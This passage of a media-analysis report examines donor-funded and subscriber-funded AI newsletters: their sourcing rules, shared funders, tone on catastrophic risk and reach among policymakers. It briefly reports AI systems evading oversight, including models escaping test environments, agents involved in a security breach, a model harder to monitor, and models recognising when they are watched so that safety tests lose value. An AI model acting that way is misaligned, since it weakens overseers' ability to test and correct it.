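| Checking | May check facts with sources, but never sends them drafts | Flags doubtful sourcing; no full fact-checking |
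| People it criticises | Asks for a response before publication | Invites complaints after publication |
| Requests not to be written about | No stated rule | Tries to honour them |

Transformer's rules favour the reader. A lobbyist can't retract an embarrassing on-the-record remark, and a company can't polish its employee's words. The drawback is that cautious people say less or refuse to talk. However, Transformer's reporters will talk off the record first and then discuss which parts the source would put on the record. This gives the source something close to quote approval, because she can withhold remarks she regrets.

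Mowshowitz's confidentiality rules, which he sets out on Don't Worry About the Vase, favour the source. An engineer who has never dealt with the press can talk to him without first learning journalists' terms. If she lets something slip, he will ask whether she meant it to be confidential. But a chief executive could use the same rule to withdraw a revealing remark, and readers would never know. Mowshowitz also tries to prevent readers from inferring anything from what he leaves out.

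Leaving people out on request is kind to someone who has stumbled into a public argument, but it also lets people avoid criticism by asking. Mowshowitz makes an exception for those he judges too closely involved in events.

Transformer promises to put criticisms to their targets before publication, although the targets may not reply. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that AIN, a group that opposed the bill, did not respond to several requests for comment. It does quote Andrew Gounardes, a state senator who backed the bill and put the opposition down to "willful ignorance" or something "more nefarious". Mowshowitz has no stated rule about asking first. He usually criticises published statements, so readers can see the target's own words, but contacting the target might still clear up a misunderstanding. He corrects the web version when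 someone points out an error, but subscribers who read only the email may miss the correction unless he repeats it in a later post.

He says he can't fully check everything because he publishes quickly and keeps everything free, and he isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few. Too few would presumably mean he spends too long checking. He also shortens and tidies quotes, usually without marking the changes, and advises readers to look at the original when it matters. That advice works for a blog about public documents, but readers who doubt a quote from a Transformer interview have no original to look at, so Transformer has a greater need for strict rules.

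### When a donor funds both the publication and its sources

Coefficient Giving pays for many of the research groups that journalists consult about AI. One is Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. According to Stan, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Another is Epoch AI, which publishes widely used data on AI models and computing power. Epoch's list of donations includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly as much as the $23.1 million the Tarbell Center has received from the same funder since 2022.

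The selection effect also applies to sources. If a Transformer article quotes a Redwood researcher, cites an Epoch AI chart and reaches a conclusion that fits both, all three may be right. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be, because the same donor chose to support them all.

Transformer's disclosure rule covers its funders and their staff, but not people at other organisations that the same funders support. For example, it would apply to a Coefficient Giving employee but not to an outside researcher whose whole salary comes from Coefficient Giving.

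Tarbell also helps its trainees find sources. Hashim told Filan that its fellowship spends a lot of time introducing journalists to experts, partly so that they know whom to call later. This probably makes their articles more accurate, and it also gives Tarbell some influence over which experts they call. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, was for a time both a source for Tarbell's journalists and one of its donors. He stressed that his praise for their articles did not mean that they shared his opinions.

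### The sources in one Transformer article

Irwin's article on auditors is an example of this, but one article isn't enough to establish how often Transformer quotes people who share its funders. The table covers the first four people she quoted.

| Person | Position | Link to Tarbell's funders |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Frazier | Professor, University of Texas School of Law | A Coefficient Giving grant to his university, for unrelated research |
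| Ben Snyder | Director of state policy, Encode | Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute |
| Sara Jacobs | Member of Congress | None through an employer |
| Nat Purser | Director of US policy, AVERI | AVERI has received money from Coefficient Giving |

Frazier's entry shows why a search by employer can mislead. Open Philanthropy gave his employer, the University of Texas at Austin, a grant for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, but Frazier works on law. He is also a senior editor at Lawfare, a site about law and national security. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank well outside the usual circle of AI safety groups.

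Snyder's link is fairly weak. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, names seven institutional funders. Two of them have also supported Tarbell, together providing less than a tenth of its recorded funding. Encode refuses donations from companies and from executives at frontier AI companies, but accepts them from ordinary employees there.

The strongest link is Purser's. A former head of policy at OpenAI founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to push for independent safety audits, and Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving. So Coefficient Giving was helping to fund both a group that promotes audits and a publication examining whether audits could work.

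Irwin gave the four people's jobs when she introduced them, but not their employers' funders. Transformer's policy did not require more, because none of them worked for a funder of Transformer. She did say that AVERI designs standards for audits, which told readers about its most direct interest, since such a group would matter much more if the law required audits.

There is little sign that the shared funding softened the article. Its main point, that there are too few people to do the auditing, is awkward for supporters of the policy. Purser herself called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", although she thought the difficulty could be overcome. Still, none of the four quotes expresses doubt that outside audits are a good idea. An article about staffing doesn't have to reopen that argument, but asking how to make audits work, rather than whether to have them, suits both Transformer's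 stated view of AI and its main donor's.

### Who pays the evaluators

Supporters of independent audits want auditors with no ties to industry or government, which leaves philanthropists as an obvious source of money, at least at first. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned how independent such auditors would be. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. He argued that all but a few belong to a network that grew on effective altruism money and in which the same people keep appearing. His example was Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, who had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

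Bak-Coleman is a hostile source who calls warnings that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". A shared employment history also doesn't show that anybody's evaluation was wrong. Frazier had given Irwin a more innocent explanation for such overlaps, that "the AI universe is a very small one". Few people can do the work, so the same people keep appearing.

To protect its independence, METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. Its supporters include Longview and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. Longview and the fund have also supported Tarbell. If a Transformer reporter took up Bak-Coleman's question, she would be investigating her own publisher's donors and would have to disclose that.

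Writers without grants can have similar ties. Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's choice of METR, and he has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide which applicants to support. This does not show that he recommended money for METR, or that he would have judged it differently without this tie. Timothy B. Lee has no donors, but Understanding AI was indirectly linked to Coefficient Giving while Tarbell was supporting his reporter Kai Williams. If Williams quoted Epoch AI during that time, he was in much the same position as a Transformer reporter quoting it would be.

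To find out whether donor-funded publications rely more on their funders' other grantees, a researcher would have to count the sources in many articles about the same events, including some from reader-funded newsletters and ordinary newspapers, and check what funding each source's employer was receiving at the time. Records of that funding are patchy. Trace warns that its figures for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others". Some of METR's money comes through pooled funds, which makes the original donor hard to identify.

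Transformer could extend its disclosure rule to anyone whose employer shares its main funder, but the field has so few large donors that the disclosure might appear too often for readers to keep noticing it. A narrower rule would cover only sources whose organisations have a stake in the story's outcome. Under that rule, Irwin would have told readers who funds AVERI, but a reporter who used an Epoch AI chart on computing power would not usually need to add a disclosure.

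## Tone on catastrophic risk

The donor-funded Transformer, AI Safety Newsletter and Don't Worry About the Vase all treat an AI catastrophe as a serious possibility, while some subscription-funded writers are dismissive of the idea. Donors who fear a catastrophe might be responsible for this difference in tone, but the worried writers whose views are best documented held them before the donors paid them.

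### What the publications say they believe

Transformer's editors write in a published statement of the publication's views that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, tools that would radically reshape society, and a chance that such tools would put society as a whole at risk. Beyond that, they call "deep uncertainty" the only correct response to the current state of AI. Their staff disagree among themselves, and the editors encourage them to share their own opinions.

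The statement commits them to very little, since someone could sign it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent or 60 percent. The editors' promise to cover AI "through that lens" probably matters more. A newsroom that looks at AI this way will tend to give more space to a model that escapes its test environment than to one that does people's homework, whatever each reporter thinks of the odds.

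Asterisk has no such statement about AI. The closest its editors come is a remark that the future will be "very big and very strange". Asterisk attributes all views to its contributors, "especially where they contradict each other", and they do contradict each other in its debate on AI and economic growth. But people who disagree about growth can still agree that AI might kill everyone, so the debate is weak evidence of a range of opinion on catastrophic risk. Essays that dispute the danger itself would be stronger evidence.

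Zvi Mowshowitz tells readers of Don't Worry About the Vase that his weekly update starts with the practical uses of language models and moves on to catastrophic and existential risk, and that he hopes they will stay for the second part. He tries to avoid heavily political topics because he thinks they distract people.

Timothy B. Lee had different interests when he launched Understanding AI in 2023. He wrote that people are very good at dwelling on negatives and that he found the recent pace of progress stunning. He planned to explain how the technology works and to cover law, jobs, business strategy and philosophical puzzles such as whether language models understand language, but he did not list catastrophic risk. His newsletter would therefore probably differ in tone from Transformer even if the same person paid for both.

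### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive listed the risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) as losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and said progress would still seem fast. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him. President Trump responded that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

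*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Transformer's edition of 18 September, opens with a comment signed by Hashim. He had already criticised Trump's position as terrible policy in the Guardian that week, and in the comment he argues that it is terrible politics too.

Hashim cited polls but did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In one poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another, 60 percent wanted the United States to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. Polls measure how afraid people are, which may not match the actual risk, but a reader in a hurry might remember only "63 percent" and "destroy humanity".

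He also included evidence that weakened his case. AI ranked 22nd among the issues voters cared about, and Democrats were still campaigning mainly on the cost of living. He wrote about the danger conditionally, saying that if AI kept improving as its developers expected, voters would want the government to act on job losses, cyber disasters or "more terrifying loss-of-control incidents". He sounded surer about the politics, and predicted that Trump's inaction would hurt him politically. He named no bill that he wanted passed, although Transformer ran an opinion article that week in which Julian Gewirtz argued that the United States would have to regulate AI at home before it could persuade China to cooperate.

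The edition also covered objections at length. David Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if their unreleased models scared them. If they didn't, he would conclude that they wanted regulation written to suit them, or that the whole thing was "an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop rather than ask the government for rules. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected instead that slowing down would not be enough, because models were getting so good at recognising when people were watching them that tests of their behaviour were losing their value.

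Sacks and Vance objected to the companies' request for regulation. In the remarks that Hashim and colleagues quoted, neither argued that AI was safe. Trump was the only person quoted on the controversy who dismissed the fear itself, and he is easy to discount. More careful sceptics were writing that week, and quoting one of them would have given readers a better sense of the disagreement.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter had covered the same events three days earlier in *AISN #81*, headlined "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) opened with the sudden attention the subject was getting, and presented extinction as Coxon's concern rather than as an established danger. They attributed claims more carefully than they would in November, when their own organisation was leading the campaign against Anthropic. The issue's other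 main story covered concerns that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

Fortune, a commercial business magazine, ran a more frightening headline than either of them: *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan reported that researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. The quoted phrase was Coxon's, and a news editor would have wanted it in the headline whoever owned the magazine.

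### Mowshowitz's position

Mowshowitz had defended a slowdown a month before Amodei's essay, when an open letter called Pacing the Frontier was circulating. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed. The letter's opponents, he said, wanted AI to move fast by historical standards, while most of its signatories wanted it to move at least that fast and objected only to something much faster still. He accepted that a slowdown would give some group a collective say over part of the world's future, and that there were reasons to worry about that, but he thought this was a reason to look for the best way to do it.

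Mowshowitz sounded more worried in November. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance of disaster if the world pressed ahead as fast as it could. Christiano wanted to pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment were ready. Mowshowitz called this message urgent and told readers it mattered more than his own commentary.

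The 50 percent figure was Christiano's, and Zvi Mowshowitz's own predictions that month were less precise. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, then added, "We also might not." A week later, in *AI #196* (2026), he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

Even so, Mowshowitz is gloomier than Amodei, the chief executive whose warning started the September argument. Amodei published a second essay on the subject in the autumn. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it frustrating that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserted, without really arguing for it, that all would be well if everyone did their jobs.

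### Sceptics with paying subscribers

Ben Thompson, who writes the subscription newsletter Stratechery, also took Amodei's proposal seriously but reached the opposite conclusion. Reece (2026), a blogger who wasn't sure he agreed, quoted the end of Thompson's 14 September update. Thompson found a national or global regime to regulate intelligence so repellent that he would rather "roll the dice" and trust people to cope. "Surviving isn't everything," he wrote; "living freely counts for an awful lot as well."

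Thompson did not say there that the danger was imaginary. He and Mowshowitz both saw that slowing AI means giving somebody power over it, but disagreed about whether the safety was worth the loss of freedom. Rating them on a scale from calm to alarmed would miss much of that disagreement.

A week later, in *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allowed that the companies' calls for a slowdown might be sincere, but pointed out that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. He welcomed the debate about the philosophy and psychology of people in AI who were "obsessed with doomsday scenarios".

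Andrew Sharp, whose site Sharp Text belongs to the same subscription bundle, was blunter. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) considered anxiety about AI rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible".

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, distrusted Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and called an unregulated race between a handful of companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He doubted that a company winning that race and preparing to sell its shares could be trusted to slow it down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in his own newsletter, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but that bank regulators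 are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

| Publication | Source of money | Headline | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 18 September | Grants | Trump's AI stance is politically toxic | The government should act, and voters will punish Trump if it doesn't |
| AI Safety Newsletter, 15 September | Parent organisation's donors | Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye | Reports the fear of extinction and the calls for a slowdown |
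| Don't Worry About the Vase, August | Private patrons and voluntary subscriptions | The Pacing of the Frontier | Slow the very fastest progress |
| Tech Policy Press (Karpf), 17 September | Asks for donations | Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei | The race is dangerous, and the industry can't police itself |
| Stratechery, 21 September | Subscriptions | Frontier Overhangs | A slowdown may be sincere but would also suit the companies |
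| Sharp Text, 18 September | Subscriptions | Some of All Fears | Anxiety is rational, but the recent alarm is irresponsible |

How much funding seems to explain a publication's tone depends on how Mowshowitz is classified. If he is reader-funded, then reader-funded writers cover almost the whole range of opinion, from deep worry to Sharp's irritation, which is much wider than the gap between Mowshowitz and Transformer. Funding would then explain very little. But his anonymous patrons arguably make him donor-funded. In that case, every publication in the table that clearly relies on large donors takes catastrophe seriously, and the two that rely on subscriptions are the least sympathetic to alarm about it.

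These few writers happened to cover the same argument, so the pattern could easily be chance and might not hold if a few more were included.

### Donor influence, selection and audience capture

If the pattern is real, donors might be changing what writers say or choosing writers who already agree with them. Paying readers might also be pushing the writers they fund towards calm or alarm. Each of these explanations would leave different evidence.

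If donors influence a writer's tone, it should change when the funding does. Kai Williams is the obvious case to check, because his funding moved from Tarbell to subscribers. If Tarbell's support had made his articles more alarmed, they should have become less so after the change. But the news became more alarming around the same time. Subscribers were supporting him by June 2026, and the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face came that summer, followed by the September warnings. An increase in alarm could simply reflect those events. A fairer test would compare his articles before and after the change with Lee's on similar subjects, since Lee covered the same news and had no donors.

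The other publications offer even less to compare. Asterisk has always had the same main funder, and AI Policy Weekly never ran without donor funding before it closed. The private weekly summaries that Hashim wrote before he launched Transformer might show whether his tone changed, but he may have been franker with insiders than with strangers.

Hashim made much the same argument in the Guardian and in Transformer within a few days, and Karpf published his in Tech Policy Press and in his own newsletter on the same day. Both writers expressed the same opinion in each outlet, which counts against the idea that an outlet's funder sets its tone. Hashim's case isn't decisive, though, because Tarbell employed him when he wrote for the Guardian.

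Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, from early 2026, also fits poorly with a simple theory of donor influence. Amodei had just published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and a publication under orders to spread alarm would have had little reason to attack it in a headline. Mowshowitz was kinder to the essay in Don't Worry About the Vase's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calling it good in many respects and saying it had slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

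If selection explains the tone, writers should have held their views before the money arrived, and there is some evidence that they did. Mowshowitz was worried about AI long before he wrote about it full-time, and Hashim had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he joined Tarbell. The Center for AI Safety selects openly. Its advertisement for a newsletter editor and other staff, in *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, invited applications from people interested in "reducing AI risk alongside a talented, mission-driven team". People who didn't believe in the risk would be unlikely to apply.

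Selection and influence can also work together. A worried writer who knows that his funder is worried too has less reason to reconsider, and nobody could tell from his articles whether he holds his view out of conviction or partly because of the funding.

Audience capture is harder to test because it can predict almost any tone. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. He wrote that earlier warnings had died out within their own community, but a year of incidents and breakthroughs had made the public more receptive, and some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached it.

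If fear sold subscriptions as well as it spreads posts, reader-funded newsletters should express more alarm than grant-funded ones. Thompson and Sharp don't fit this pattern, but their subscribers may want calm analysis of technology and business. Audience capture would then predict calm from them and alarm from a writer with frightened readers. Without independent evidence of what readers wanted beforehand, the theory could account for any tone and so couldn't be tested.

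Sharp supplied a little of that evidence. A few weeks before his September article, a listener to his podcast wrote in to berate him for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified by AI. He instead went on to criticise the alarm more strongly. One angry email may not represent his audience, and more of his subscribers may have been pleased.

Writers with no subscriptions to sell can also see what their readers like. The Center for AI Safety published twelve newsletters between June and November 2026. The six with main headlines about cyberattacks, escaped models, recklessness or fear of AI received an average of 42 likes each on Substack, against 27 for the six about elections, diplomacy, regulation and new models. An editor who wanted more likes would have a reason to choose alarming headlines. But the four most popular issues ran consecutively from 4 August to 15 September, so readers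 may have been reacting to frightening events in those six weeks rather than to the headlines.

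## How many policymakers read them

Transformer's editors write for people who make decisions about AI, and reaching them is a large part of the case for funding it. None of the publications, including Transformer, seems to have said how many officials read it, and at most they publish their total number of subscribers.

### The subscriber lists

Transformer had more than 11,000 subscribers in April 2026, according to its *We're hiring a Head of Audience*. It had about 6,000 around its relaunch in September 2025, so it gained about 700 a month. Its goal of more than 20,000 by the end of 2026 required gaining more than 1,100 a month. It doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, but at the earlier pace it would have had about 16,000 by early December.

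Transformer's earlier target was much higher. In spring 2025, it advertised for a managing editor to help it reach 40,000 subscribers within a year, but it got just over a quarter of the way.

AIWI, a group that campaigns on whistleblowing in the AI industry, said on 2 December 2025 that Transformer had more than 13,000 subscribers. That is more than Transformer reported four months later, when it said its audience was growing fast. AIWI was publicising a Transformer article that featured AIWI prominently, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. It may also have counted people who follow Transformer on Substack but don't get its emails. Transformer's figure is more reliable because Transformer can see its own list and had no reason to understate it in a job advertisement.

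The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter had more than 23,000 subscribers in May 2026, about twice as many as Transformer. Reader-funded newsletters can be far larger. Understanding AI had more than 290,000 subscribers in August. The researcher Sebastian Raschka also takes paid subscriptions for his blog, which publishes long technical articles about AI. He announced in 2026 that it had passed 200,000 subscribers (*200,000 Subscribers*).

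Figures for Zvi Mowshowitz are weaker. An online profile, *Zvi Mowshowitz* (2026), says he had more than 33,000 Substack subscribers in about April 2026. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase* says that "hundreds" of them pay. Rice asked other Substack writers about that label for *Substack's curious leaderboards* and found that "hundreds" means at least 100 and "thousands" means at least 1,000, so Mowshowitz had between 100 and 999 paying readers. His Substack list also misses some of his audience, because he keeps a second copy of the blog on WordPress and lets anyone republish his posts with credit and a link.

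Asterisk publishes no circulation figure. It earned $12,501 from printed copies in 2024, which would mean about 625 copies if they sold for $20 each, so most of its readers are presumably online. An early description, which a guide to effective giving reproduces under the title *Asterisk*, defined the audience as "the wider penumbra of people who care about improving the world", rather than officials in particular.

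### How many officials a list could contain

A publication with few subscribers needs a very high share of officials among them to reach as many officials as a large general one. If 1 percent of Understanding AI's subscribers worked in government, it would reach about 2,900 officials. The last column of the table gives the share that each of the other publications would need to reach the same number. These shares are hypothetical.

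| Publication | Subscribers | Date | Who gave the figure | Share needed for 2,900 officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI | More than 290,000 | August 2026 | Publisher | 1% |
| Import AI | More than 100,000 weekly readers | 2026 | ITU profile of its author | 3% |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | More than 33,000 | About April 2026 | Third-party profile | 9% |
| AI Safety Newsletter | More than 23,000 | May 2026 | Publisher | 13% |
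| Transformer | More than 11,000 | April 2026 | Publisher | 26% |
| Asterisk | Not published | – | – | – |

Hashim built Transformer for people in AI policy, so a quarter of its subscribers could conceivably work in government. But many lobbyists, think-tank staff, company employees and other journalists want the same news.

But Transformer may not need thousands of officials as readers to influence policy. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress had two aides who followed AI, that would be 1,070 people, equal to about a tenth of Transformer's list. A newsletter that reached only the few dozen people who draft AI bills could matter more than one with 2,900 readers in tax offices and local councils.

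### What is known about the readers

Timothy B. Lee's March 2026 survey of Understanding AI readers is the best public evidence about who reads any of these newsletters, but he did not report what share of respondents worked in government. More than 1,000 of the newsletter's roughly 190,000 subscribers answered. A quarter were engineers, scientists, IT staff or other technical workers, and another 15 percent were founders, executives or managers. Lee reported that 27 percent were actively involved in developing or deploying AI. He also mentioned students, retirees, doctors, lawyers, and readers in education, health care and investment.

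Lee wrote up the results for advertisers, who care more about company budgets than about legislation, so he had little reason to single out officials. The survey couldn't have counted them precisely anyway. If 10 of 1,000 respondents had worked in government, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, or about 900 to 3,500 people, even with a random sample. Lee's sample wasn't random, because keen readers are more likely to fill in a survey, and his list has since grown by about 100,000.

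Transformer ran its own reader survey in the same month. Its *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* asked readers for five to ten minutes and offered a draw for five $100 vouchers. Transformer doesn't appear to have published the results.

Their published claims are vaguer. The 2025 advertisement for a managing editor said that Transformer's subscribers "include senior officials in the US and UK governments", and Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter* repeated the claim late that year. Hashim told Filan that "quite a lot of policymakers read it." He is probably right, since people in government were already getting his private summary before he launched Transformer. But the claim about senior officials would be true even if only two in each country subscribed. The April 2026 advertisement reported "particular expansion in DC", which is encouraging for a publication about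 policy, though some of those new readers may be lobbyists or journalists.

Transformer could easily get a minimum figure for its policymaker readership by counting the government and legislature email addresses on its list. The count would miss officials who sign up with a personal address.

### Subscribers who don't read

Some subscribers never open the emails. *State of the Hub 2026* (2026), a report on a network of newsrooms, found that a median of 63 percent of subscribers were engaged in a given month, based on email opens. At that rate, about 6,900 of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers would have been engaged in April. Transformer's true rate could well be higher, because people who follow AI policy for a living have a stronger reason to open it.

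*Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?* (Newton, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that newsletter open rates were falling across the industry. The Journal also cited figures from Beehiiv, a newsletter host. AI bots had requested Beehiiv's content hundreds of millions of times in 30 days, which led to only 58,000 visits to its sites.

Those bots can also make the count too low. In March 2026 the US Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official use by aides. An aide who asks one of them for the week's AI news might learn of a Transformer scoop without subscribing to Transformer or opening its site. Likes are no better a guide to readership, because an official has good reason not to like a post about AI regulation under her own name. Five of Mowshowitz's posts from the spring had between 21 and 63 likes on Reletter's listing.

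### How the publications look for officials

Transformer has been a briefing for policymakers from the start, and it does the most to reach them. Hashim kept most items in the weekly edition to about a sentence so that it was quick to read. By April 2026 Transformer was also paying for LinkedIn advertising campaigns, a sensible way to reach people by occupation.

Transformer then advertised for a head of audience, its first job outside the editorial team, at $92,000 to $128,000 for an American candidate. The person would run the LinkedIn campaigns and the referral programme, work with reporters and editors on headlines and framing, and might try to get reporters onto radio and television. Transformer has no subscriptions to sell, but it has a growth target, which can lead editors to choose headlines that get clicks, much as the need for subscription revenue can.

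Few reader-funded newsletters could afford this. If a head of audience earning $110,000 a year brought in the 9,000 subscribers Transformer wanted to add between April and December, a year's salary would come to about $12 per new subscriber, before any spending on advertising. At his price and conversion rate, Lee earns less than 79 cents a year in subscriptions for each person on his list. Advertising revenue adds to that, but he would still have trouble recovering $12. A donor who wants officials to be well informed might consider $12 a bargain for reaching the right official but a waste for reaching a student in another country.

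Transformer also sought a policy reporter who could work in Washington. *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter* (Roush, 2026) announced Veronica Irwin's appointment in February. Irwin had previously covered cryptocurrency regulation. A reporter who regularly calls congressional offices gets stories from them and also makes their staff aware of Transformer.

Most readers of Understanding AI find it through channels that have little to do with government. Some come from Substack's own recommendations, and newsletters by writers such as Nate Silver, Noah Smith and Matt Yglesias have each sent Lee thousands of subscribers. Yglesias and Silver write a lot about politics, so some officials probably came that way, but only by chance. Respondents to Lee's survey showed a fair amount of interest in AI policy, though less than in language models. His advertisers have more use for the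 19 percent of respondents who control a technology budget and the 25 percent who advise on one.

Mowshowitz tells readers of *Don't Worry About the Vase* to pick the parts they find most valuable, and he marks the most important ones in bold in the table of contents. He doesn't present it as a service for officials. The Center for AI Safety's short summaries are easier for a busy official to use.

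### Whether paywalls keep officials out

There is no direct evidence that paywalls stop officials from reading Understanding AI. A subscription costs $79, which is low for someone on a professional salary, and many posts are free. But getting an office to pay may be more trouble than the subscription is worth, and a junior aide who is only slightly curious about AI probably won't spend her own money.

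A paywall probably does more harm when people share articles, which matters because senior officials often rely on their staff to choose what they read. Each weekly edition of Transformer opens with a link for people who were forwarded it. An aide can send it to her boss, who can open every article. If she sends him a link to one of Lee's paid posts, he will see only the introduction and a request to subscribe.

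For policymakers, lack of time may be a bigger obstacle to reading than price. An official with twenty minutes might learn more from a short paywalled article than from the start of one of Mowshowitz's very long free updates. Free access helps Transformer mainly because its weekly briefing is also quick to read.

### Evidence that officials use them

There is little public evidence that officials use these newsletters in their work. No survey of legislative staff seems to cover them, and there seems to be no well-known case of a lawmaker citing one in a hearing.

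Interviews are weaker evidence, because politicians talk to many outlets they don't read. When Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer about their bill on AI audits, they presumably thought its readers were worth reaching. Whoever gave Transformer the draft of Trump's executive order on state AI laws probably thought so too.

Officials may also see Transformer's reporting in other outlets. Transformer lists the New York Times, the Guardian, Politico and Axios among the outlets that have cited it, but doesn't say how often. A story that Politico picks up could reach more of Congress than Transformer's own email does. Hashim's opinions may also have reached more of Congress through his September article in the Guardian than through the email.

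Other nonprofit newsrooms have found stronger evidence. In May 2025, Julianne McShane reported on cuts to federal grants that the Women's Bureau administered. According to the Center for Investigative Reporting's *Fall 2025 Impact Report* (2025), Representative Rosa DeLauro cited her reporting that month while questioning the labor secretary at a House hearing, and the Labor Department quietly posted the grants again in July. Anyone can check a hearing transcript, so this is good evidence that a member of Congress used the article.

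It is weaker evidence that the article changed the department's mind. DeLauro's questions may have mattered more than the reporting behind them, or the department may have had other reasons. The Center for Investigative Reporting also has an interest in the more flattering explanation, since impact reports help nonprofits raise money.

### Why readers are not the same as influence

Officials often read things that don't change their minds. Some read a newsletter to find out what their opponents are planning. Others subscribe because they already agree with it. An official who already worries about AI, for example, may subscribe to the AI Safety Newsletter and vote just as she would have without it.

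Newsletters also compete with people who can get an official's attention for days, rather than the few minutes it takes to read a weekly briefing. In March, Transformer relayed a report that the Innovative Future Collective, a group that includes lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, had been sponsoring luxury trips for congressional staff to visit AI companies.

In the same edition, Hashim wrote that if anyone in Washington or Westminster brought up AI that builds its own improved successors, people would probably respond with "chuckles and Skynet jokes". By then he had been writing publicly for policymakers for nearly two years. His readers may have been exceptions, but Transformer had clearly not changed the general view in either government. The events of that summer and September probably did more to change opinion than any newsletter could.

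Better evidence of influence would connect a particular article to a particular decision. In the March edition, for example, Hashim urged policymakers to demand data from AI companies on how much of their research AI was doing. If a bill later required that data, a researcher could ask its drafters where they got the idea. They might well name GovAI, the research group that proposed the measures Hashim recommended. Transformer would then have helped spread the idea without being its source, which is probably the most common kind of influence for a news publication.

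An experiment could test whether Transformer influences legislative staff. Transformer already pays to advertise on LinkedIn, so it could show its advertisements only to staff in a randomly chosen half of US state legislatures. A year later, researchers could ask staff in all 50 legislatures the same questions about AI policy and compare the bills they had worked on. The effect might be too small to detect with 50 legislatures, especially if few people clicked. But random selection would address the main weakness of counting subscribers, which is that people who sign up for an AI newsletter were already interested in AI.

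## Credibility with readers and critics

Readers may doubt an accurate report once they learn who paid for it. If Transformer reports that a company has weakened a safety rule, most readers cannot check the claim, so they have to decide how far to trust Transformer. Someone who learns that its main donor fears AI may reasonably trust it a little less on that subject. Critics can therefore make a story less credible by pointing to its funding, even if they find no mistake in it.

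### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In mid-October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas related to its court fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation.

Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for a story's reporting, rather than about what the story said. The reporter was on a Tarbell fellowship, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helps fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure, which earlier readers probably never saw.

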